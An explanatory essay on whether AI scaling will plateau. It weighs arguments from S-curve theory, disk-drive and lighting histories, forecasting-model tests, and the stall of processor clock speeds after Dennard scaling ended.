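# S-curves and historical technology plateaus as guides to the future of AI scaling

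## The argument from stalled technologies and the terms it needs

An S-curve rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. Its ceiling is the level it approaches but does not pass. Many technologies have followed something like an S-curve, because engineers struggle with an early version, find improvements quickly once they understand it, and then find fewer. A plateau is a long period in which a chosen measure of performance hardly improves, and a restart is the return of rapid improvement afterwards. AI scaling means improving AI systems by increasing compute (computing power), data and model size, in training or in use. It has brought fast and fairly regular gains for several years. People who expect the gains to continue and people who expect them to stop have both cited the history of older technologies.

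The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did so in June 2024, in an essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their target was the view that language models would keep improving with size for many more orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They cited processor clock speeds, which stopped rising in the 2000s, and aircraft speeds, which stopped rising in the 1970s. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

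1. No exponential trend continues for ever.
2. Some technology trends have stopped suddenly, and nothing in the earlier data showed that the end was near.
3. Commercial choices helped to stop them, because further increases no longer repaid their cost. AI developers face similar choices: they have used most of the readily available training data, and cost pushes them towards smaller models.
4. Therefore the past regularity of AI scaling is no good reason to expect many more orders of magnitude of it.

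The conclusion is about what the evidence supports and is not a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left, or none. In December 2024, after press reports that three leading developers had run into trouble with their next models, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. Citing clock speeds to show that AI is about to stall is a stronger claim than they made.

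The usual reply, which the blogger Scott Alexander gave in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), concerns timing:

1. Every exponential trend flattens eventually.
2. That is equally true at the start of a trend, in its middle and near its end, so it carries no information about the date.
3. To show that a trend will flatten before some particular level, a forecaster needs evidence about the date, either from a model of what drives the trend or from the lifespans of comparable trends.
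4. Therefore the certainty of eventual flattening is no reason to expect AI to flatten before it reaches any particular level.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests, since both accept that AI scaling will end and that the trendline alone does not show when. They disagree about what to assume in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor regard extrapolation as baseless speculation, which leaves the burden of proof on whoever forecasts more growth. The reply about timing shifts that burden to whoever forecasts a stop. The poor record of AI forecasters does not settle the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that researchers had been terrible at predicting how far the current paradigm (the basic technical approach of the day) would go, and a reader replied in a comment on the essay that for ten years the errors had mostly been underestimates.

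Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that AI progress has sped up since 2024 on three of the four measures it examined.

### From compute to capability

The dispute centres on language models, which learn by predicting text. A developer breaks a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. Scaling means increasing the number of parameters, the amount of data, and the compute, which in training is the number of arithmetic operations performed. Developers can also use more compute when running a finished model, for instance by letting it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

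The standard measure of training is prediction error on text the model has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the correct token, its error on that token is −log p. The average over many tokens is called loss, cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

A power law is a relation in which each multiplication of the input changes the output by a fixed factor. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" as claiming such a relation between performance and model size, dataset size and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute, a common form is

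error = E + a · C^(−b)

where C is compute, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data, and E is a floor, the error that remains because text is partly unpredictable. Take b = 0.05 for illustration. Ten times the compute then cuts the error above the floor by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what is left by 11% again. Halving it takes about a million times the compute. Returns diminish from the very beginning on a curve like this, so diminishing returns are not in themselves a sign that a plateau is near.

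Falling error also differs from rising capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the company's internal error figures, measured on its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. He writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures are natural logarithms, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to going from a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens to a choice among 2.1. Nobody could have predicted the mathematical results from that change, as Pachocki concedes. He also notes that written-out reasoning drastically raises capability without changing this error.

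Narayanan and Kapoor made a related objection in 2024, that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, while users care about what it can do. Pachocki draws a more hopeful lesson from the same gap. He expects further transformative capabilities once the error reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He is extrapolating from a handful of models at one company, the kind of inference Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

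Two other measures are meant to capture capability more directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

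The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only when compared with others.

### The logistic curve

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

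Here y is the quantity of interest, t is time, and L is the ceiling. The constant k is the initial growth rate, when y is still far below L, and t0 is the date of the inflection point, when absolute growth is fastest and y is half of L.

The proportional growth rate is k(1 − y/L). It is 90% of its initial value when the quantity is at a tenth of its ceiling, 50% at half the ceiling, and 10% at nine tenths. Growing from a tenth to nine tenths of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k, or a little over six of the early doubling times. Something that initially doubled every seven months would do this in under four years.

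While y is much smaller than L, the formula reduces to y ≈ L · exp(k(t − t0)), which is an exponential. A low ceiling with an early inflection point can therefore produce the same data as a high ceiling with a late one. The reply about timing rests on this algebra.

Some AI measures also use logistic curves, but to describe a model's chance of success on a task or question. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to each model's chance of success against the logarithm of task length. Because the horizontal axis is task length, the curve doesn't show how AI progresses over the years. Epoch AI also uses a logistic function in a mathematics index that it built for comparison with its main one. It sets the chance that model i answers question j correctly at σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where σ is the logistic function, θ_i is the model's ability,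 b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ability has no upper limit in this formula, but a percentage score on a single test can't exceed 100%, so scores on any benchmark that models eventually master will trace an S-curve whether or not AI is slowing down.

### Performance, effort and adoption

A technology has more than one S-curve, although people speak of "the S-curve". One curve shows performance over time, as in a record of the fastest aircraft in each year. This curve matters most for whether AI will plateau, but it is the hardest to interpret because it combines how much effort people made with how much improvement that effort produced.

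Measuring performance per unit of effort removes part of that mixture, because it plots performance against money, researchers or compute instead of time. The power law of AI scaling is a curve of this kind. Suppose compute grows tenfold every two years and b is 0.05. The error above the floor then falls by 11% every two years. If spending levels off, the improvement from extra compute levels off too, even though the power law has not changed. An output trend (growth in what developers achieve) can therefore stop because the input trend (growth in what they spend) has stopped, even if no technical ceiling is near.

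Progress can also speed up without faster spending. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that an acceleration in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing part of the research. Outsiders cannot check that attribution well because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the attribution is right, "effort" must also be defined carefully, because progress per unit of compute has improved while progress per unit of research labour,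 including work done by AI, may not have.

The logistic formula has a plausible mechanism when applied to adoption by users, because people often take up a product after meeting others who have it. New adoptions then depend on the number of users multiplied by the number of people still without the product, which gives the growth rate above. The ceiling can also be roughly estimated from the number of potential users, whereas there is no comparable count for estimating a ceiling on performance.

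Adoption can trail performance by decades. Narayanan and colleagues observe that the technology of the web had mostly settled by the mid-1990s, but web applications took another one to two decades to realise its potential. They expect a similar lag for AI, partly because a system that can do a task may still not do it reliably enough to work unsupervised. The speed of adoption is therefore weak evidence for or against a technical plateau, though people often conflate adoption with performance in public debate. Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford's long-running study of AI concluded in November 2026 both that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". The second conclusion is weak evidence for the first, because AI could remain unprofitable for years while its performance kept improving.

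### The outside view and its choices

Using old technologies to forecast a new one is a form of reference-class forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people usually predict from the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. Their corrective became known as the outside view. A forecaster collects a reference class, a set of past cases with known outcomes, and starts from the spread of those outcomes before adjusting for what is special about the new case. If three of ten comparable bridges opened on time, the forecaster starts with a 30% chance that the eleventh will too, and only then considers the engineer's plan.

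For AI, it is hard to say which cases are comparable, because several classes are defensible and none is obviously the right one. AI scaling looks like a trend that might stop at any time when compared with the speeds of aircraft and processors, but like one that might run for decades when compared with the falling price of computation. Earlier AI techniques are a less encouraging comparison. Narayanan and colleagues recall that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, produced breakthroughs in games about a decade before they wrote and raised hopes of general intelligence, but then failed to generalise beyond narrow domains.

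Both sides also chose their examples by outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor chose clock speeds and aircraft because those trends had stopped, so the two cases show that sudden stalls happen but not how often. The counterexamples in Astral Codex Ten, including the growth of installed solar power (an adoption curve), come from a list of trends that forecasters wrongly expected to flatten. A usable reference class needs a rule for including cases that is set before anyone looks at the outcomes.

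Even when everyone agrees on which case to examine, the choice of metric can decide whether it counts as a plateau. Processor clock speeds stalled while transistor counts kept rising. OpenAI's error figures are a similar case. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to them and found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) cites the figures to support the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and for 2026 that seems right. But someone who had seen only this series at the end of 2025 might well have reported a plateau. During those same years, the time horizon kept doubling and, according to Epoch AI's analysis, progress on its index sped up.

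Epoch AI's results also vary with the metric. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth is based on WeirdML, a benchmark that allows a model five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. It showed steady progress without acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived.

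METR has since tried to widen its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful.

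The technology writer Ramez Naam takes this argument furthest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that can be automatically marked pass or fail, and that the task lengths AI can manage in real research are far shorter and grow more slowly than forecasts from the METR chart imply. He relies largely on company data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That rate is low for anyone expecting an automated researcher soon, but it doubled in seven months. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

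## The S-curve theory of technology and how it fared in tests

The S-curve entered management theory in the 1980s, mostly through two books. In *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981), Devendra Sahal proposed that technologies mature because they reach limits of scale or of complexity. A limit of scale appears when engineers make a working design much larger or much smaller. If they double every dimension of a beam, for instance, its weight rises eightfold while the cross-section that carries the load grows only fourfold. A limit of complexity appears when they add parts to improve performance. Going from 100 parts to 200 raises the number of pairs that might interfere with each other from 4,950 to 19,900. Both kinds of limit apply to a particular design, so a different design may escape them.

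Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, made the idea popular with *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). In his account, as summarised by Gans, Kearney and colleagues in *Choosing Technology* (2020), early spending on a new technology produces little, because researchers are still learning and many of their experiments fail. After an inflection point the same spending produces much more. The gains then taper off as the technology approaches physical or architectural limits. Foster applied the scheme to artificial hearts, polymer chemicals and tyre cords, among others.

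He also meant it as a forecasting tool, which lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe as an analysis of effort put in and results achieved. He therefore plotted performance against engineering effort instead of time. On a plot against time, the line would look flat both when further work achieves little and when hardly anyone is working on the technology.

Foster advised managers to work out their technology's natural limit, see how close it was to that limit, and move to a successor in good time. Established firms tend to wait too long. They keep spending on the flat part of the old curve while a newcomer spends on the steep part of the next one, and this difference in returns is the attacker's advantage.

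Gans and colleagues credit Foster with one forecast that came true. He used the rate of improvement per unit of effort in DRAM, the main kind of computer memory chip, to predict that competitive advantage would shift from chip makers to software makers. But this forecast was about business, and memory chips went on improving for decades, so its success doesn't show that the method can predict where a technology will stop improving.

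### Disk drives

Clayton Christensen, then at Harvard Business School, checked the theory against the history of disk drives in two 1992 papers, both titled "Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve". Drive makers competed on recording density, the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk. Christensen saw no S-curve in the industry-wide record. Density rose about 34% a year from 1970 to 1989, a rate that doubles it every 28 months and multiplies it by about 260 over the whole period.

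Progress was less steady at individual firms. The standard technology of the period combined a read-write head made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, with a disk coated with iron oxide particles. IBM left this technology at about 3.5 million bits per square inch, while Fujitsu stayed with it and reached 30 million, almost nine times as much. That gain would take more than seven years at the industry's average pace. Control Data and Fujitsu also each hit a plateau and then roughly tripled their density, so anyone who had taken either plateau for the technology's limit would have underestimated that limit by a factor of about three.

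Christensen concluded that the forecast of a limit can cause the plateau. Engineers decide that a technology is nearly exhausted, and managers move people and money to its successor. The old technology then stops improving at that firm because so few people are working on it, and the lack of progress seems to prove the engineers right. In Foster's terms, effort per year has fallen sharply, while progress per unit of effort may have hardly changed. If a firm moves four fifths of its engineers and the rest stay as productive as before, yearly progress falls by 80%, even if the technology is far from any limit.

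The comparison between IBM and Fujitsu shows that the old technology could still be improved a lot, but it doesn't quite establish the rest. Fujitsu's engineers may have benefited from advances in electronics or manufacturing that came after IBM's decision, in which case IBM faced a real but temporary obstacle. IBM's switch could also have been sensible, even with plenty of room left to improve the old technology, if the new one promised faster gains. However, Christensen found that firms that switched components early gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old ones, which counts against Foster's advice.

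Gans and colleagues find a paradox in the theory. Managers are supposed to use S-curves to decide where to invest, as if the curve were a fact about the technology, yet its shape depends on where they invest. They resolve this by treating a technology as having a family of possible curves. A firm that rushes to sell an early version gets quick gains but a low ceiling, while one that explores for longer starts slowly but gets a higher ceiling. They even suggest that strategy limits long-run performance more than physics does.

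That claim seems too strong for the evidence. The main example is a pair of electric-car companies, Better Place and Tesla, which both bet on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built its business around swapping existing batteries at roadside stations, sold fewer than 1,500 cars, and went into liquidation in 2013. A company's failure for lack of customers is little evidence of how far batteries can improve. The cited laboratory experiment by Manso and Ederer is more relevant. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could try out locations, recipes and prices. Of those whose pay depended on profits throughout, 40% found the best location, compared with 80% of those whose pay depended only on profits in the second half. Everyone had the same opportunity, so the first group's lower success rate came from its incentives. But lemonade stands have no physical limits, so the experiment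 doesn't show how much incentives matter where such limits exist.

Forecasts can also help bring about the progress they predict. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) cites Gordon Moore's own suggestion that Moore's law drove chip makers to invest heavily, because each wanted to reach the predicted performance before its competitors.

The same ambiguity affects the AI evidence. OpenAI's error figures fell slowly for years before the bend in early 2026. Researchers may have faced a technical obstacle that they later overcame, or the company may have put its effort elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how much work went into reducing that error each year.

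### Changes of architecture

Christensen's second paper was about the layout of the whole drive. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, had defined an architectural innovation as one that changes how a product's components fit together without changing the components. The successive generations of smaller disk drives were largely architectural innovations. Christensen found that established firms led in new components, contrary to what Foster's attacker's advantage implies, but that newcomers had the advantage when the architecture changed.

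His explanation is based on what customers wanted. The established firms sold to makers of large computers, who had no use for small drives because these held less than large ones. Makers of smaller machines cared about size and bought them anyway. The small drives then improved on the measures the older customers valued, until they were good enough to take over the original market as well.

This is a second problem for the S-curve as a forecasting tool, and measuring effort properly would not solve it. A manager choosing a measure for the vertical axis will naturally pick the one that current customers care about. The new architecture looks poor on that measure for years. The manager may plot every point correctly and still miss the threat, because the chart doesn't show what makes the new architecture attractive.

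Christensen later built this finding into his theory of disruptive innovation, which became far better known than the disk-drive papers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, researchers have published few quantitative tests of the theory, and those do not confirm it. The point about axes doesn't depend on the larger theory, but the disk-drive evidence covers only one industry over two decades.

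### Steps and flat periods

The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the theory on technologies other than disk drives. They examined performance data for 23 technologies in *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution: Strategic Law or Self-Fulfilling Prophecy?* (2004), and for 14 technologies in four markets in a 2005 journal article. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, often more than once, whereas the theory predicts a single smooth rise and a final levelling off.

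One of Sood and Tellis's cases is gas-discharge lighting, which makes light by passing a current through gas. It stagnated for years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, a rival that improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. Someone applying S-curve theory in the middle of that period would have seen textbook signs of maturity in its rapid early growth, long plateau and better successor.

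A single step looks much like a small S-curve. Repeated steps are awkward for the theory because, at the time, the end of one step looks the same as the end of the technology's progress.

Sood and colleagues then turned the observation into a forecasting model, Step And Wait, and compared it with eight others. They recorded the performance of each technology's best commercial product in each year, for a total of 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies. The technologies came from six markets: external lighting, computer memory, display monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries.

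Step And Wait has two parts, one for the size of the next improvement and one for the time until it comes:

expected step = M · u · exp(r · wait + effects of covariates)

expected wait = K · v · exp(s · last step + effects of covariates)

M and K are constants shared by all technologies, and u and v describe how large this technology's steps and how long its waits tend to be. The constants r and s allow steps and waits to be linked, for example if a longer wait tends to bring a larger step. The covariates are five facts about the technology: when it came to market, how many others entered that market before it, how many it competes with, how many steps it has already had, and the average wait between them.

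To estimate u, the model combines the technology's own history with that of the others. Leaving the covariates aside, the forecast for the next step after n past steps is

M · (b + sum of past steps) / (M · n + a − 1)

where a and b describe the typical technology in the data. With no past steps, the forecast is simply that typical value, M · b / (a − 1). As n grows, it approaches the technology's own average step. The formula for waits works in the same way, so the model can make a forecast even for a technology with no track record.

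The model has no ceiling. Over a long enough period, a technology in this model grows at an average rate equal to its typical step divided by its typical wait. The growth is exponential but happens in jumps, and the covariates can slow it down or speed it up.

### The five-year test

Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of data, 2005 to 2009, and used each model to forecast them from the earlier years. Three of the rival models were S-curves: the logistic, the asymmetric Gompertz curve, and the Bass model, which marketers use for the spread of new products. A fourth was a plain exponential, the form of Moore's law. Two more allow for irregular steps: the Tobit II model and the Gupta model, which marketers developed to forecast when shoppers will next buy something and how much. The last two were a regression on yearly changes and a forecast of no change.

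The comparison was reasonably fair to the rivals. In the standard smooth models, an analyst fits each technology separately. Sood and colleagues rebuilt these models to use data from all the technologies at once, and built a second version that also used the covariates (both are described in an appendix). They also started every rival's forecast from the last known data point, which generally improved it.

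The table gives the median error across technologies. Sood and colleagues took logarithms of performance before fitting, and the size of the errors makes sense only on that scale. An error of 0.20 then means the forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.22, and 0.45 means a factor of about 1.57. The percentages in brackets are the error as a share of the actual value.

| Model | Path it assumes | Median error without covariates | Median error with covariates |
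|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Steps and flat periods | 0.20 (5%) | 0.13 (7%) |
| No change | Flat | 0.24 (6%) | not applicable |
| Gupta | Steps and flat periods | 0.26 (7%) | 0.31 (8%) |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 (8%) | 0.31 (7%) |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 (8%) | 0.56 (21%) |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 (9%) | 0.32 (7%) |
| Tobit II | Steps and flat periods | 0.41 (14%) | 0.34 (16%) |
| Exponential | Smooth exponential | 0.45 (12%) | 0.30 (7%) |
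| Regression on yearly changes | Irregular changes | not applicable | 0.55 (13%) |

Step And Wait had the lowest error in both versions, but its lead was modest, and on the percentage measure with covariates it tied with the exponential, the logistic and the Gompertz curve. These percentages also make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because they too appear to be percentages of a logarithm. For a technology that has improved a hundredfold since its introduction, an error of 7% on this scale is an error of nearly 40% in actual performance.

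The forecast of no change beat every model without covariates except Step And Wait, and its error of 0.24 was also lower than that of any rival that used covariates. This is probably because many of these technologies changed slowly. For 11 of the 25, Step And Wait predicted an average wait of more than five years, so the most likely outcome in the test period was no change.

The results for single technologies support the same conclusion. Step And Wait did best, or tied for best, on 10 of the 25. On five of those ten its average error was zero, almost certainly because it forecast no change and none occurred. It did much worse when performance changed. For LED lighting, every model's forecast was off by a factor of three or more, and Step And Wait's by about four. Sood and colleagues suggest that their model could have alerted car makers to the rise of lithium-ion batteries before 2006,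 but they didn't test it on lithium-ion, and the LED result gives some reason to doubt the claim.

Without covariates, all three S-curves clearly outperformed the exponential. With covariates, the logistic and the exponential had nearly the same median error, though the logistic was the best model for five technologies and the exponential for only one. So this test doesn't support rejecting S-curves in favour of smooth exponential growth.

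Sood and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that Moore's law does not hold for technology in general. They fitted an exponential to each technology and found growth rates from about 1% a year for one kind of lamp to about 82% for wireless data transfer. In a common version of Moore's law, performance doubles every 18 months, which is growth of 59% a year. Only wireless and fibre optics approached or exceeded that rate.

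Their doubling time for magnetic storage, 28 months, matches the one implied by Christensen's figure of 34% a year. Magnetic storage also had unusually frequent predicted steps, with an average improvement of about 42% every 15 months, compared with about 12% every 20 years for the incandescent bulb. Steps that frequent look like a smooth line, so Christensen's steady industry record and the step pattern of Sood and Tellis may be the same behaviour at different speeds.

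### How far the tests reach

The data have limits, some of which Sood and colleagues acknowledge. Six markets is a small sample, and technologies within a market tended to behave alike, so the 25 technologies amount to fewer than 25 independent cases. A few had hardly any history before the test period, including one type of display that came to market in 2004, the year before the period began.

Using commercial products to measure progress also accounts for some of the flatness. Laboratory performance may improve every month, but the record stays level until a company releases a better product. Sood and colleagues assume that no small improvements occur between steps, and they suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. A flat stretch reflects what buyers could get at the time, but it may not mean that engineers had run out of ideas.

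Sood and colleagues use one measure of performance for each market, such as pixels per square inch for monitors, which misses the compactness of flat-panel LCD screens. They suspect that makers of older technologies improve less on the usual measure once customers begin to want something else. A plateau in the data could therefore mean that makers had changed their goal. The data also leave out cost to buyers.

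The most serious problem with using these data to judge Foster's theory is that they don't include research spending. His curve relates performance to effort, but all of these tests relate it to time. A long flat period followed by a jump is compatible with his theory if firms lost interest in a technology and then came back to it. The tests do count against the version people usually cite, in which performance rises and then levels off over time.

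Gans and colleagues write that researchers can measure S-curves, citing a 2013 paper by Nagy and colleagues. That paper compared formulas for forecasting the falling cost of 62 technologies. A power law in cumulative production gave the best forecasts, with a plain exponential close behind. This is better evidence for smooth trends in cost than for S-curves in performance. It need not conflict with Sood and Tellis, because the average cost of an industry's output can fall steadily while its best product improves in jumps, much as a chain of component changes can add up to smooth progress for a whole system.

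The S-curve holds up as a description of one firm's work on a fixed design or component, where gains tend to dwindle after a period of rapid improvement. It also describes many completed histories fairly well, once someone has chosen the measure and knows the outcome. But it has done poorly at predicting whether a flattening curve has reached its ceiling, which is the question that matters most to the argument about AI. Performance flattened at Fujitsu and Control Data and in gas-discharge lighting, then improved a great deal. This problem is separate from the statistical difficulty of fitting a logistic curve before growth has slowed.

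The no-change forecast's success doesn't transfer to AI either. It did well in markets where five years often passed without any improvement, whereas METR's time horizon would double eight or nine times in five years if it kept doubling every seven months. A flat stretch in one AI company's results would be much better evidence of a ceiling if the company had kept up its effort on that approach and competitors who also kept working on it had stalled at about the same level.

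## Processor clock speeds and the move to multicore chips

Processor clock speeds were one of Narayanan and Kapoor's two examples of a trend that stopped suddenly, and in this case rival firms did stall at about the same level. A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. In *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, Gruener calculated that Intel's clock speeds rose more than 750-fold in 25 years, from 5 megahertz (million steps per second) in 1979 to 3.8 gigahertz (billion) in 2004. That is about 30% a year. The Ryzen 9 9950X3D, one of the fastest desktop chips that Intel's rival AMD sold in 2025, peaks at 5.7 gigahertz, so speeds rose only about 2% a year over the next two decades. At the old rate, a 2025 chip would have run at about 1,000 gigahertz.

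### Dennard scaling

Transistors are tiny switches. Each time one switches, it charges or drains the wiring connected to it, and the energy turns into heat. The power this takes is

P = C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance (the charge that the transistor and its wiring hold per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. Most transistors sit idle in any given step, but this only adds a constant factor, which cancels out below.

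Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor by a factor s and divide the voltage by s as well. The capacitance falls by s. The transistor also switches s times faster, so the clock speed can rise by s. The new power per transistor is

(C/s) · (V/s)² · (s · f) = P/s²

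The transistor's area also falls by s², so power per unit of chip area stays the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), s was typically 1.4 for each new generation of chips. Chip makers could therefore fit twice as many transistors into the same area and run them 40% faster without producing more heat.

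Dennard and his team also built transistors scaled down by a factor of five (s = 5) and compared them with the larger originals. After they rescaled current and voltage by five, the two sets of measurements nearly matched. But the transistors did not scale properly when nearly switched off, which later became important.

Now suppose that engineers keep shrinking the transistors but can't lower the voltage. The power per transistor becomes

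(C/s) · V² · (s · f) = P

Each transistor uses as much power as before in an area s² times smaller, so power density rises by a factor of s². With s = 1.4, it doubles every generation and is 32 times as high after five. Engineers can slow this increase by keeping the clock speed constant as well, but density still rises by a factor of s, or 40% a generation.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor conducts when the voltage on its control terminal exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, an energy barrier holds the electrons back, but their thermal energies vary and a few always get over it. This leakage current falls exponentially with the ratio of the barrier's height to the thermal voltage kT/q, which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature and does not change as transistors shrink.

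The National Research Council estimates that leakage rises about tenfold for every 100-millivolt reduction in a transistor's threshold voltage. Thresholds were historically around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible. Halving that to 400 multiplied leakage by 10,000, which designers could still tolerate because it had started so low. Once transistors reached the 90-nanometre generation, leakage was a noticeable part of a chip's total power, and the threshold hardly fell any further.

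The supply voltage then had to stay high too, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the supply and threshold voltages. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) shows that supply voltage had been falling in proportion to transistor size, at roughly 10 volts per micrometre. From the 130-nanometre generation onwards it fell slowly if at all. The paper also explains that designers chose the stopping point. A lower threshold allows a lower supply voltage at the same speed, which reduces switching power but increases leakage, and the best compromise has leakage at about 30% of switching power. Transistors still work at voltages above and below the limit set by this trade-off.

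Chip makers had never followed Dennard's scaling rules exactly. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s so that chips would stay compatible with other components. This was practical because they had moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses power mainly when its output changes. The voltage later fell, but according to Horowitz and colleagues, power density rose 30-fold, mainly because clock speeds were doubling every generation instead of rising by 40%.

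Designers got the extra speed by splitting the handling of each instruction into more and shorter steps, as on an assembly line. By the National Research Council's measure, a step lasted 60 to 90 times as long as a basic logic gate takes to respond at the end of the 1980s, and 12 to 25 times as long by 2003 or 2004. Shortening the steps further brought little extra performance and a lot of extra heat. Processors were meanwhile approaching 130 watts, the most that air cooling could remove. Faster transistors and shorter steps had both raised clock speeds, and both ran into the same power limit within a few years.

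### From 10-gigahertz forecasts to two cores

Little of this was visible in the clock speeds themselves. *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff, February 2002) reported that Intel had run part of a processor at 10 gigahertz, when its fastest product ran at 2.2. A month later Intel's technology chief, Pat Gelsinger, predicted that the typical desktop computer of 2010 would have a 30-gigahertz processor, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002). In a Tokyo speech covered by IT World Canada, he predicted 15 gigahertz and a billion transistors for the same year. Intel's flagship desktop chip of 2010 had about 1.2 billion transistors, close to his prediction, but it ran at 3.3 gigahertz, less than a quarter of the speed he had predicted in Tokyo.

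Independent forecasts were no more accurate. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* predicted 8 to 10 gigahertz within five years, assuming a supply voltage of about 0.85 volts. The industry's 1999 roadmap, quoted by Design & Reuse, was more cautious and projected 3.5 gigahertz in 2004 and 4.15 in 2005. Intel was ahead of that schedule in the year its clock speeds stopped rising.

In May 2004 Intel dropped Tejas and Jayhawk, the planned successors to its Pentium 4 and Xeon processors, and Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that the company now expected to ship dual-core chips for desktops and notebooks in 2005. A core is a complete processor, so a dual-core chip can work on two sequences of instructions at once. The switch brought dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. The Kurzweil Library's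 *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) summarises a New York Times report in which Intel acknowledged a "thermal wall" and IBM's Bernard Meyerson said that "classical scaling is dead". *Intel Cancels 4-GHz Pentium 4* (Hachman, 2004) reports that in October Intel also gave up on a 4-gigahertz chip it had delayed in July.

Intel and AMD released dual-core desktop chips in the spring of 2005. In 2006 Intel replaced the Pentium 4 design with the Core 2 Duo, which descended from Intel's laptop processors. It ran at less than 3 gigahertz but was faster than the chips it replaced.

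Transistors could switch faster after clock speeds levelled off, but hardly any buyer would pay for the power and cooling. IBM sold a mainframe with a 5.5-gigahertz processor in 2012, for customers who could pay for elaborate cooling, and enthusiasts using liquid helium have pushed desktop chips past 9 gigahertz for short periods. Another possible explanation is that Intel caused the plateau by moving its engineers, as Christensen suspected in the case of disk drives. Intel's spokesman gave this some support when he told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties had nothing to do with the cancellations and that dual-core chips made more business sense. But Intel's rivals had every reason to keep raising clock speeds if they could, and none got far.

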